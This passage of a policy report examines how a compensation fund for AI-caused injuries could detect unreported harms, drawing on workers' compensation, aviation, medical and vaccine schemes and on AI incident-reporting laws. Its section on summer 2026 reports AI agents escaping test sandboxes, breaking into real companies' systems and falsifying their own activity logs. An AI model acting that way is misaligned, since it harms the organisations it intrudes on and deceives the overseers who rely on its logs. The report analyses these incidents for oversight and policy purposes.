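The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research centre, helped survey 699 people in British Columbia who said they had been injured or made ill by work in the previous three years. IWH (2021) reports that 53.7% of those who lost at least two days of work did not claim. About 40% of these non-claimants didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and 36% thought a claim wasn't worth the trouble, often because they had sick pay. About 12% feared getting into trouble or said their employer had pressured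 them.

IWH estimates the rate of claim suppression at 3.7% to 13.0% of the sample and considers the lower end more likely. The low figure counts people who lost at least two days of work and did not claim because of pressure or fear. The high figure counts everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, including some who claimed anyway. Both figures rely on workers' memories and their own judgment of whether they were entitled to benefits.

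Pressure can also come from colleagues. Patterson, writing for a Canadian labour group, describes an employer that put a large television in the lunchroom and said it would be removed when the first compensation claim came in. In the IWH survey, 40.7% of employers whom workers accused of suppression ran bonus schemes for avoiding accidents, compared with 6.4% of the others. That doesn't prove the bonuses caused the suppression, because an employer keen to avoid claims may both offer bonuses and suppress claims.

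American studies also find that many injuries go unreported, but their estimates vary widely. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 of these studies in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries. An average would mean little because the studies measured such different things. The low figure comes from carpentry apprentices asked about any injury at work, and the high one from nursing home staff with low back pain in the previous three months.

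One of the reviewed studies found that workers with more severe injuries were more likely to file for compensation. Among Michigan workers with work-related pain that a doctor had identified, 68% did not file. That share fell to 45% among those who lost time at work and 27% among those who missed more than seven days in a row. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* reports a similar pattern for Australia as a whole, where 35.9% of injured workers received compensation in 2010, compared with 80% of those who missed more than a week of work. An AI fund would probably receive claims for most hospital stays that patients could trace to an AI system, but for few of the minor failures that might have given an earlier warning.

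Ontario, Canada, shows why a fall in claims is hard to interpret. In 2004 the province substantially strengthened experience rating. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and found lower claim rates after the change, including for lost-time injuries and permanent impairments. But the rates were already on a long-term trend, and the change applied to every firm, leaving no obvious comparison group. The pattern across different kinds of claim suggested that firms may have been managing their claims and costs. Claims would have fallen whether workplaces became safer or more injuries went unreported. Viscusi and Moore's estimate largely avoids this problem because it is based on deaths.

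### Estimating what nobody reported

Estimating how many harms a fund has missed requires a second record of harms to compare with the fund's own. One method for making this comparison is capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, for example, they catch some, mark them, return them and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

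A fund could do the same with injuries. Suppose 60 people claim for injuries that an AI system caused in one city, doctors separately report 50 people with such injuries, and 30 people appear in both records.

| | Doctor reported | Doctor did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Victim claimed | 30 | 30 |
| Victim did not claim | 20 | Unknown |

The fund has received claims from 30 of the 50 people whom doctors reported, or 60%. If it has also received claims from 60% of the other injured people, then its 60 claims represent 100 injured people in total. The two records contain 80 different people, so 20 would be missing from both.

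The calculation assumes that the records are independent, so that a victim who claims is as likely to have a doctor's report as one who doesn't. But a doctor who recognises the cause may tell the patient to claim. The records then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of missing cases is too low. Statisticians measure this link with an odds ratio, which is 1 when the records are independent. Multiplying the first estimate by the ratio gives the corrected number of missing cases. If the odds ratio is 5, 100 people are missing from both records instead of 20, and the total is 180 injuries.

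Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method to six US states. They matched workers' compensation cases with injuries that employers had reported in a survey by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. To match them, they compared details such as the employer, the worker's surname and date of birth, and the date of the injury. They left out injuries too brief to qualify for income benefits, because some states' compensation data would not include them.

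In Oregon, 59,499 injuries appeared in both workers' compensation records and the survey, 47,086 only in workers' compensation and 16,479 only in the survey. The same calculation gives about 13,000 injuries in neither. Across the six states, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that workers' compensation had missed more than 180,000 injuries and the survey almost 340,000, with about 69,000 missing from both. The share of injuries that reached workers' compensation ranged from 65% in Minnesota to 93% in Washington.

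These estimates probably understate how many cases were missing, as Boden and Ozonoff point out. The same person at a firm may fill in the survey and file the compensation claims, and a worker who never tells a supervisor will rarely appear in either. If the odds of a case appearing in one record are five times higher when it appears in the other (an odds ratio of 5), the number missing from workers' compensation rises above 450,000. The true ratio is unknown, and estimating it would take a third source or further assumptions.

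Workers' compensation recorded injuries more completely than the survey in five of the six states. Boden and Ozonoff suggest this is because workers lose money if a compensation claim goes missing, but have little reason to check whether their employer included the injury in the survey. Their explanation supports the case for a fund. The two states with the most complete compensation records, Washington and West Virginia, also had a single public insurer. In the others, many insurers and administrators passed their data to the state, and cases may have been lost on the way. Boden and Ozonoff say they have no evidence that this happened, but it is plausible, and a single AI fund would avoid the extra step.

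### Immunity for pilots who report

Aviation regulators took a different approach and made reporting less risky for pilots. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a voluntary scheme for reporting safety problems. It soon asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports, because pilots would speak more freely to an organisation that couldn't punish them. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved before it stores a report. It also sends the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing.

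That slip can be valuable. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
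- The pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act on a violation it learns about from radar or a passenger. A pilot therefore gains most from reporting an event that someone else may also report. This is much the same incentive as in the developer's calculation.

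The exclusion of accidents matters most for a compensation fund. In aviation, an accident is generally an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages an aircraft. NASA passes reports of accidents, with names attached, to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. So the immunity mainly protects people who report near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. A similar scheme for AI would cover few of the events that lead to serious claims on a compensation fund.

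A fund also can't copy the anonymity that pilots have when they report. It has to know which firm's system was involved so it can set the levy, and who the victim was so it can pay them. It could run a separate channel for near misses, where an engineer or pharmacist reports a fault before it hurts anyone. But AI engineers would have less incentive to report than pilots do, because a pilot who reports is protecting a personal licence and an AI engineer usually has none.

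Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for counting incidents. Nobody knows how many pilots stay silent, and the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data state that fewer than 20% of the reports go into the public database. A rise in reports about one runway might mean that the runway has become more dangerous, or only that pilots have become more likely to report problems there.

### What happened when a hospital admitted its errors

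The University of Michigan Health System tested whether admitting a failure invites lawsuits, as many firms will assume. Before 2001 it typically handed each malpractice claim to a defence lawyer. From July 2001 it investigated each claim internally, and admitted fault and offered compensation when it found an error. Otherwise it explained why it had found none, and defended the claim vigorously if necessary. By February 2003 the programme was also looking for injuries through reports from staff, patients and families, and passing what it learned to the teams responsible for patient safety.

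Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, compared 1,131 claims from mid-1995 to September 2007, before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
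| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital system's revenue. *Medical Error Disclosure Program Cuts Costs, Claims* (Joszt, 2014) reports that a later study of gastroenterology alone, by Megan Adams and colleagues, also found lower claim rates and costs.

The programme may not have caused all of this. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. But the study does show that a large hospital system could admit its errors for years without a surge in claims. The developer may therefore be overestimating the cost of reporting when it puts it at $2 million.

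The benefit to patients is less clear. The hospital system paid about 53 claims a year before the change and 32 afterwards, and the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Care may have become safer, or fewer injured patients may have received money. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it counted claims, not injuries. Kachalia and colleagues also couldn't tell which claims came from patients and which began with the hospital's own disclosure.

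Michigan's programme wasn't a no-fault scheme either, because it paid only when it found an error. The hospital system also had the unusual advantage of employing its doctors and owning its insurer. It generally settled in its own name, so a doctor who admitted a mistake rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. An AI developer could protect its engineers in the same way. But the developer, the software company and the pharmacy chain don't share an insurer, and an admission by one of them may help the others shift the cost of compensation onto it.

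### One vaccine law and two separate records

The 1986 law that created the vaccine compensation programme also authorised the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination so that officials can look for dangerous patterns. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run VAERS, while another part of the health department runs the compensation programme.

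A report to VAERS does not start a compensation claim, and a compensation claim does not necessarily lead to a VAERS report, as Hesse, Atanasoff and colleagues explain in *Shoulder Injury Related to Vaccine Administration (SIRVA)*. A parent who sends the court hundreds of pages of medical records may therefore add nothing to VAERS, the database that safety officials search.

The separation between the compensation programme and the CDC made shoulder injuries from badly placed injections laborious to study. Doctors at the programme published the first 13 cases in 2010, and these injuries rose from 2.5% of compensation claims in 2011 to 41.9% in 2016. In 2017 the CDC and the programme began a joint review of the claims. Staff searched the government's compensation database for terms such as "bursitis", read the medical summaries and copied the details by hand into a new database.

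An AI fund could automatically send every claim to a safety database, without the claimant's name. Each database entry should record whether a victim, a deployer or a developer first reported the harm. Otherwise, because every claim would appear in both the fund's records and the database, nobody could use one to estimate what the other had missed.

### What would make silence cost more

Direct claims by victims look like the best starting point. In the earlier example, the warfarin patient filed through the pharmacy's app, which would let the pharmacy chain hide the form or offer him a voucher instead. The fund should run its own form and accept claims without the firm's involvement. Telling people the fund exists would matter even more than keeping firms out of the process, the Canadian survey suggests, because ignorance accounted for over three times as many missing claims as employers'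 pressure. AI users are probably harder to intimidate than employees, since few depend on the developer for their wages, but they are also less likely to know that they have a claim.

Audits can find harms that victims miss. An auditor could compare a developer's reports with its customer complaints and internal incident records. In Ontario, suppressing claims has been an offence since 2015, but few employers are audited. The Safety Mag's *Concerns about claim suppression in Ontario* quotes Chris Grawey, a community legal worker, who says there are about 300 audits a year among 330,000 registered employers. More than half of the audits find new claims. The compensation board aims them at high-risk employers, though, so audits of typical employers would probably find new claims less often.

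The law has not ended claim suppression. Premji, Begum and Laila (2025), in *Claim suppression of occupational injuries and illnesses among precariously employed immigrant workers*, studied people in insecure jobs in Ontario. Premji told The Safety Mag that almost every worker they spoke to had a story about pressure not to report, though the study hadn't set out to look for it. There are few large AI developers, so a fund could audit them far more often than Ontario audits employers. There are many more deployers, and most would rarely be audited.

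When an unreported harm is unlikely to be discovered, the penalty for not reporting it has to be very large to make reporting worthwhile. It must exceed the cost of reporting divided by the chance of discovery. If reporting costs $2 million, the penalty must exceed $20 million at a 10% chance of discovery and $40 million at 5%. A start-up with $30 million in assets couldn't pay $40 million. If harms were discovered only through audits as rare as Ontario's, with about a one in 1,100 chance each year, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

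A fund can do better by charging a developer caught hiding claims for those claims as well as the penalty. In the example with w = 0.5, a developer caught hiding $4 million of claims would pay the $5 million penalty plus $2 million on its levy. With a 60% chance of discovery, hiding the claims would cost $4.2 million on average and reporting them would cost $4 million, so the developer would report them. At w = 1, hiding would cost $5.4 million and reporting $6 million, so the penalty would have to rise to a little over $6 million to make reporting cheaper.

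Penalties also give developers a reason not to look for harms. If a badly drafted law requires a developer to report only the harms it knows about, the developer may stop searching its logs. The FAA's deadline deals with this by running from the day the pilot knew or should have known. An AI regulator would have to spell out what a developer should know, for example by requiring it to search a sample of conversations for signs of injury.

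Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of British Columbia's workers' compensation tribunal, would go further and abolish experience rating. The Safety Mag's *'Moral crisis'* reports his argument that it encourages employers to suppress claims. Abolishing it would remove that incentive, but also employers' financial reward for improving safety, and the survey suggests it would recover only a minority of the missing claims. Even if employers had suppressed the claims of every worker who mentioned pressure, a colleague's bonus or being told by an employer that they weren't eligible, those workers would make up about a fifth of those who didn't claim.

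It would be better to keep experience rating but base it on information that the firm doesn't control. Doctors in Ontario send a report straight to the compensation board when they treat a suspected work injury. The board matches about 85% of these reports to a claim, but more than 40,000 went unmatched in 2023. Some of those involve minor injuries or workplaces that the board doesn't cover. IWH (2021) linked records of treatment for work injuries in the province to compensation claims and found no claim for 36% of the episodes. If the levy depended on the doctors' reports, an employer would save nothing by discouraging a claim.

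AI has no equivalent yet. A hospital records a bleeding ulcer, but not that a chatbot recommended ibuprofen, unless somebody asks. Banks are better placed, because they already record disputed payments and could note which ones an AI agent made. Until such records exist, a fund could count a harm at half weight if the firm reports it before any victim files a claim. In the example with w = 0.5, that would cut the cost of reporting from $4 million to $3 million, and the developer would report if the chance of discovery were above 43%, rather than 57%. But it would pay only about a quarter of the cost of the harms it reported, so it would have less reason to prevent them.

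A fund could limit that loss by basing experience rating only on deaths and hospital stays, which are the hardest harms to hide. Minor claims would not affect a firm's levy, so the firm would have little reason to hide them, but it would also save nothing on its levy by preventing them.

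## What AI developers must report today

California and the European Union require the largest AI developers to report some failures to the authorities, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A compensation fund could check its claims against those reports, but only if the reports cover the kinds of injury people claim for, and legislators wrote these laws mainly with catastrophes in mind.

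### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or bodily injury.
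- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

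The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who assess these risks and warn the authorities, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect.

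The warfarin patient's bodily injury is enough harm for two of the four categories. But nobody stole the model, and most people wouldn't call a wrong answer about ibuprofen a loss of control, a term the law doesn't define. The developer would almost certainly have nothing to report. The portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts reports from the public, so the patient could file one himself, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

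The penalty is also small. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and smaller frontier developers face no fine. In the earlier example, reporting a fault cost the developer $2 million. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay a single $1 million fine than report the fault, even if it was certain to be caught.

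### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act.

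According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The developer therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion, though it could still avoid learning the facts. The Act gives injured people no right to sue over a breach.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to KPMG, the state's emergency management agency administers it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the law with the others. Probably none of these state laws would cover the bleeding ulcer.

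### Two duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. One already applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful models. They must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". Serious incidents include any that lead, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health.

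Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

This duty might cover the warfarin patient, since a bleeding ulcer that puts someone in hospital would ordinarily count as serious harm. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it for the models inside them. The institute wants regulators to interpret the duty by its purpose, which is to keep them informed about systemic risks. That reading would cover cyberattacks that damage no physical property, but it could also give a developer an excuse not to report one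 man's ulcer, since a single case is weak evidence of a systemic risk.

The other duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical products. They must generally report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. But the EU's Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, has postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's summary, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers.

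Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The duty to report incidents is in a later chapter, but in practice it is delayed too, because the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk. Pinsent Masons accordingly listed incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems when legislators agreed the delay.

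The postponed sections also require deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents. If the pharmacy assistant counts as high-risk, the pharmacy chain would have to pass on what it learned from the patient. The reports will normally go to national authorities, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

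| | California | New York | EU (most powerful models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Closely modelled on California's | Death, serious harm to health and other serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
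| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

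The EU's fines are much more likely to affect a developer's decision. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $300 million. If the company expected to be fined that much when caught not reporting, spending $2 million on a report would be worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery was above about 0.7%.

None of these laws provides compensation or requires anyone to tell an injured person that a report exists. Neither is really their aim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy.

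### How the incidents of summer 2026 came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week to understand its role.

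A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped that week, because California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI hadn't discovered it yet. The victim, a technology company, found the intrusion first because it had its own security staff and records. A patient with an ulcer has neither, so his injury could stay unexplained for much longer.

California's law didn't apply even once the facts were known. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the law's text is narrower and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI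 was testing hacking, and some agents had falsified their own activity logs.

So OpenAI may have had to report the deception. That depends on whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence. It is also not publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible was large enough to count as a frontier model.

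OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. But the Institute for Law & AI found that the company had not reported an earlier incident in May involving a public software registry, and had not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another May incident, in which agents had taken over a German website. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company had kept the incident quiet.

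Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

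Anthropic disclosed more than any American law required, admitting both its own mistake and bad behaviour by its models. But its first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and politicians were already asking what else had happened, so it is weak evidence that companies will report such failures unprompted.

OpenAI let investigators from two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. Their access covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Outsiders can therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but they know little about when OpenAI could have stopped them.

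In July, KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

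### Proposals to widen California's law

By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An executive order has since directed state agencies to recommend amendments, including one that would define critical safety incidents to cover a loss of control like OpenAI's.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to report autonomous cyberattacks, models getting around their controls, and theft of unreleased weights, even if no one is harmed. Developers would also have to report near misses and have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The state could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

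Several of these changes would help a compensation fund, especially the rule on keeping evidence. But even this wider definition would probably leave out the warfarin patient, because it covers individual deaths and serious injuries only when they involve weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crimes, loss of control or automated AI research. The institute would also have developers report anything else they consider important to public health, which might cover 40 bleeding ulcers if the developer noticed the pattern.

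### Voluntary promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might find injuries that a company had missed or hidden, but only if it examined user complaints as well as tests for extreme risks.

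The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, comes closer to a reporting duty. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it sets no deadlines, and neither Google nor Meta signed. An alert could warn other developers about a fault, but it wouldn't help anyone find the people already hurt.

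### Public incident databases

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for collecting incident reports after models are released. General-purpose models can develop unexpected abilities, and people use them in so many settings that nobody can list all possible harms in advance. Public databases already collect some reports. Volunteers send news articles to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group them by incident and record who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds news reports automatically.

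Both accept a much wider range of harms than the reporting laws do. A single false arrest or a chatbot's bad advice can qualify. But they depend heavily on press coverage, so they are far more likely to include a suicide that leads to a lawsuit than an ulcer that puzzles a hospital doctor. They rarely have the interaction log or the medical records, and they don't determine whether the AI system caused the injury. They also can't show how often a product fails, because they have no count of the people who used it without trouble.

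Comparing a fund's claims with these databases would also be a poor way to estimate how many claims the fund had missed, because the two records would not be independent. A family whose case reaches the newspapers is more likely to hear about the fund.

### The FTC's demands for documents

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

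Both companies had published accounts of their incidents that summer. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing and to write less down when something goes wrong. In the earlier example, reporting cost $2 million and hiding cost $5 million if someone found out. If a report also led to a $3 million investigation, reporting would cost $5 million too, and would never be cheaper than hiding, even if discovery were certain.

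But voluntary disclosure lets a company decide which questions to answer. The investigators at OpenAI agreed to leave out the company's own conduct, and the FTC doesn't have to accept such terms. It is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a firm that advertised safeguards it knew were failing should have more to fear than one that described a failure honestly. If the agency made hiding an incident cost $20 million once discovered, the developer in the example would report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 25%, even with the extra $3 million.

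The threat of investigation does discourage companies from reporting candidly, but that seems a reason to limit how agencies use reports rather than to stop investigating. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the EU could shield companies from sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do. A narrower rule would probably be enough for a compensation fund. The FTC could agree not to use a report against a firm that files it promptly, but still demand the underlying records and penalise false statements.

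### What a compensation claim would add

On California's form, developers report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The EU's code calls for much more, including a root cause analysis. The table compares both with the warfarin patient's claim, assuming the fund obtains the firms' records as described earlier.

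| Information | California report | Report under the EU code | Compensation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange | Short description | The model outputs that contributed | Full question and answer, with the time |
| The system | Whether internal use was involved | The model involved | Model version, added instructions, and every firm in the chain |
| The injured person | No separate entry | The victim or affected group | Name, contact details and relevant medical history |
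| The injury | Why it qualifies as an incident | The resulting harm | Diagnosis, date of first symptoms and length of hospital stay |
| The link between them | No separate entry | Chain of events and root cause | Proof that he took the ibuprofen, and other causes the doctor ruled out |
| The loss | No separate entry | No separate entry for money | $4,000 in medical bills and four weeks of lost wages |

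The claim file would best show what happened to the patient after he closed the app, which the developer can't see. The developer's report to the AI Office would better explain why the model gave the wrong answer, provided the developer had found the cause and decided that the case qualified for reporting. So officials can match the two records, the fund should give each claim a reference number and require the developer to include it in any report about the same injury.

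## How existing compensation schemes have learned from claims

Paying the warfarin patient would not explain why the assistant gave him bad advice. Since 2009, a Japanese scheme has paid families of children with severe cerebral palsy linked to birth, and a panel of specialists investigates every case it pays for.

### Japan's scheme for cerebral palsy

Cerebral palsy is a group of lifelong movement disorders caused by damage to the brain before, during or soon after birth. Lack of oxygen during delivery can cause it, but so can infections and genetic conditions, and doctors often can't tell whether better care would have prevented it. In the early 2000s Japanese obstetricians faced more lawsuits per doctor than any other specialists. Iwashita's *No fault compensation in perinatal medicine in Japan* says this contributed to a shortage of obstetricians. Most patients gained little from suing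 either, since by 2010 they were winning only about 20% of medical cases.

Japan's ruling coalition published an outline of a no-fault scheme in November 2006. The Japan Council for Quality Health Care, a non-profit organisation, launched it in January 2009, according to the council's latest yearly report on prevention, *第16回 産科医療補償制度 再発防止に関する報告書* (2026). Ushiro (2025), in *Patient safety in Japan*, recalls that patients' representatives opposed a scheme that only paid money, because they wanted to know what had gone wrong. Some obstetricians and defence lawyers feared that families would use the answers to sue. This is an insider's account, as Ushiro is on the council's board.

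Although no law requires hospitals to join, all but three of Japan's 3,279 maternity facilities had done so by July 2016. Joining costs them very little, because they pay a fixed premium for each birth and the public health insurance system adds the same amount to the lump sum it gives mothers. The premium began at 30,000 yen. Since 2022 it has been 12,000 yen, with another 10,000 yen per birth coming from the scheme's surplus, according to the council's summary of the changes, *2022年１月 産科医療補償制度 改定の概要* (2021). A hospital with many injuries pays the same rate as a hospital with none (w = 0 in the levy formula), so the scheme relies on its investigations rather than its premiums to make births safer.

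Parents normally apply through the hospital between the child's first and fifth birthdays. The disability must be in one of the two most severe grades, and it must not come from a congenital condition or from something that happened after birth, such as meningitis. Parents don't have to prove that the delivery caused it. A successful family receives 30 million yen (roughly $270,000 in the late 2010s), with 6 million at the start and 1.2 million a year for 20 years. The family can still sue, but the scheme adjusts the payments so that the family isn't compensated twice.

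### How the investigations work

The council gives each paid case to one of seven panels. Iwashita lists 14 members on each panel: nine obstetricians, a specialist in newborns, a paediatrician, a midwife and two lawyers. The panels work from the medical records and the family's account.

The panel uses everything learned since the birth, including the child's brain scans, to find the cause of the injury. It considers only what the staff knew at the time when it judges the care. Otherwise, a reasonable decision might look like a mistake simply because the baby was injured. The panel then recommends improvements, and for these it can use hindsight and the latest guidelines.

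The investigators disagreed at first about whether their reports should say that an injury could have been avoided. Patients' representatives wanted the reports to discuss this, while many doctors thought readers would take it as a finding of negligence. In December 2009 they agreed to leave it out. The panels would describe better practice instead and answer parents' questions about prevention in an annex that the council does not publish.

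Both the family and the hospital receive the report. The council puts a summary without names on its website, and researchers can apply for a fuller version. The council had sent out 4,387 reports by the end of 2025.

A separate committee looks for patterns across these reports. Its 2026 report covers 240 births since 2015 in which staff had used a suction cup to help pull the baby out. The investigators had criticised some aspect of the procedure in 122 of them. They criticised the record-keeping in 91 cases and the way staff had carried out the procedure in 44. Japanese guidelines recommend switching to forceps or a caesarean if the baby has not arrived after 20 minutes of pulling or five pulls, but in 108 of the 240 births the investigators couldn't tell how long the staff had pulled. The committee asked professional societies to design a standard form listing everything staff should record.

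Collecting claims can reveal shared problems that are hard to see in a single case. Incomplete notes at one hospital might reflect a single difficult shift, but the same gap in nearly half the cases suggests that maternity units need a better form for recording notes.

Many hospitals seem to read the prevention reports. The council's newsletter, *産科医療補償制度ニュース 第3号* (2016), reports that 72% of the facilities that answered a survey had used them to improve care, and 75% had adopted at least some of the recommendations. However, only 58% of the facilities answered, and those that ignored the reports were probably less likely to reply. Midwives' guidelines have also quoted the committee's advice on keeping records.

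In another survey in 2015, 73% of facilities and 65% of families rated the investigations of their own cases as good or very good. Both groups most often said they valued having an outside body do the analysis. Most of the dissatisfied families complained that the investigators had not found the cause. By 2019 the cause remained unclear in about 36% of the reports. Those families still received compensation, because payment depends on the eligibility rules and not on what the investigation finds.

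### Lawsuits fell, but they had already started falling

In Japan, lawsuits over obstetrics and gynaecology have fallen much faster than other medical lawsuits. The figures below count cases that ended each year. They come from the council's newsletter and, for 2015 and 2019, from the Supreme Court's *医事関係訴訟事件（地裁）の診療科目別既済件数*, a table of medical cases by specialty.

| | 2006 | 2008 | 2012 | 2015 | 2019 |
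|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 161 | 99 | 59 | 50 | 44 |
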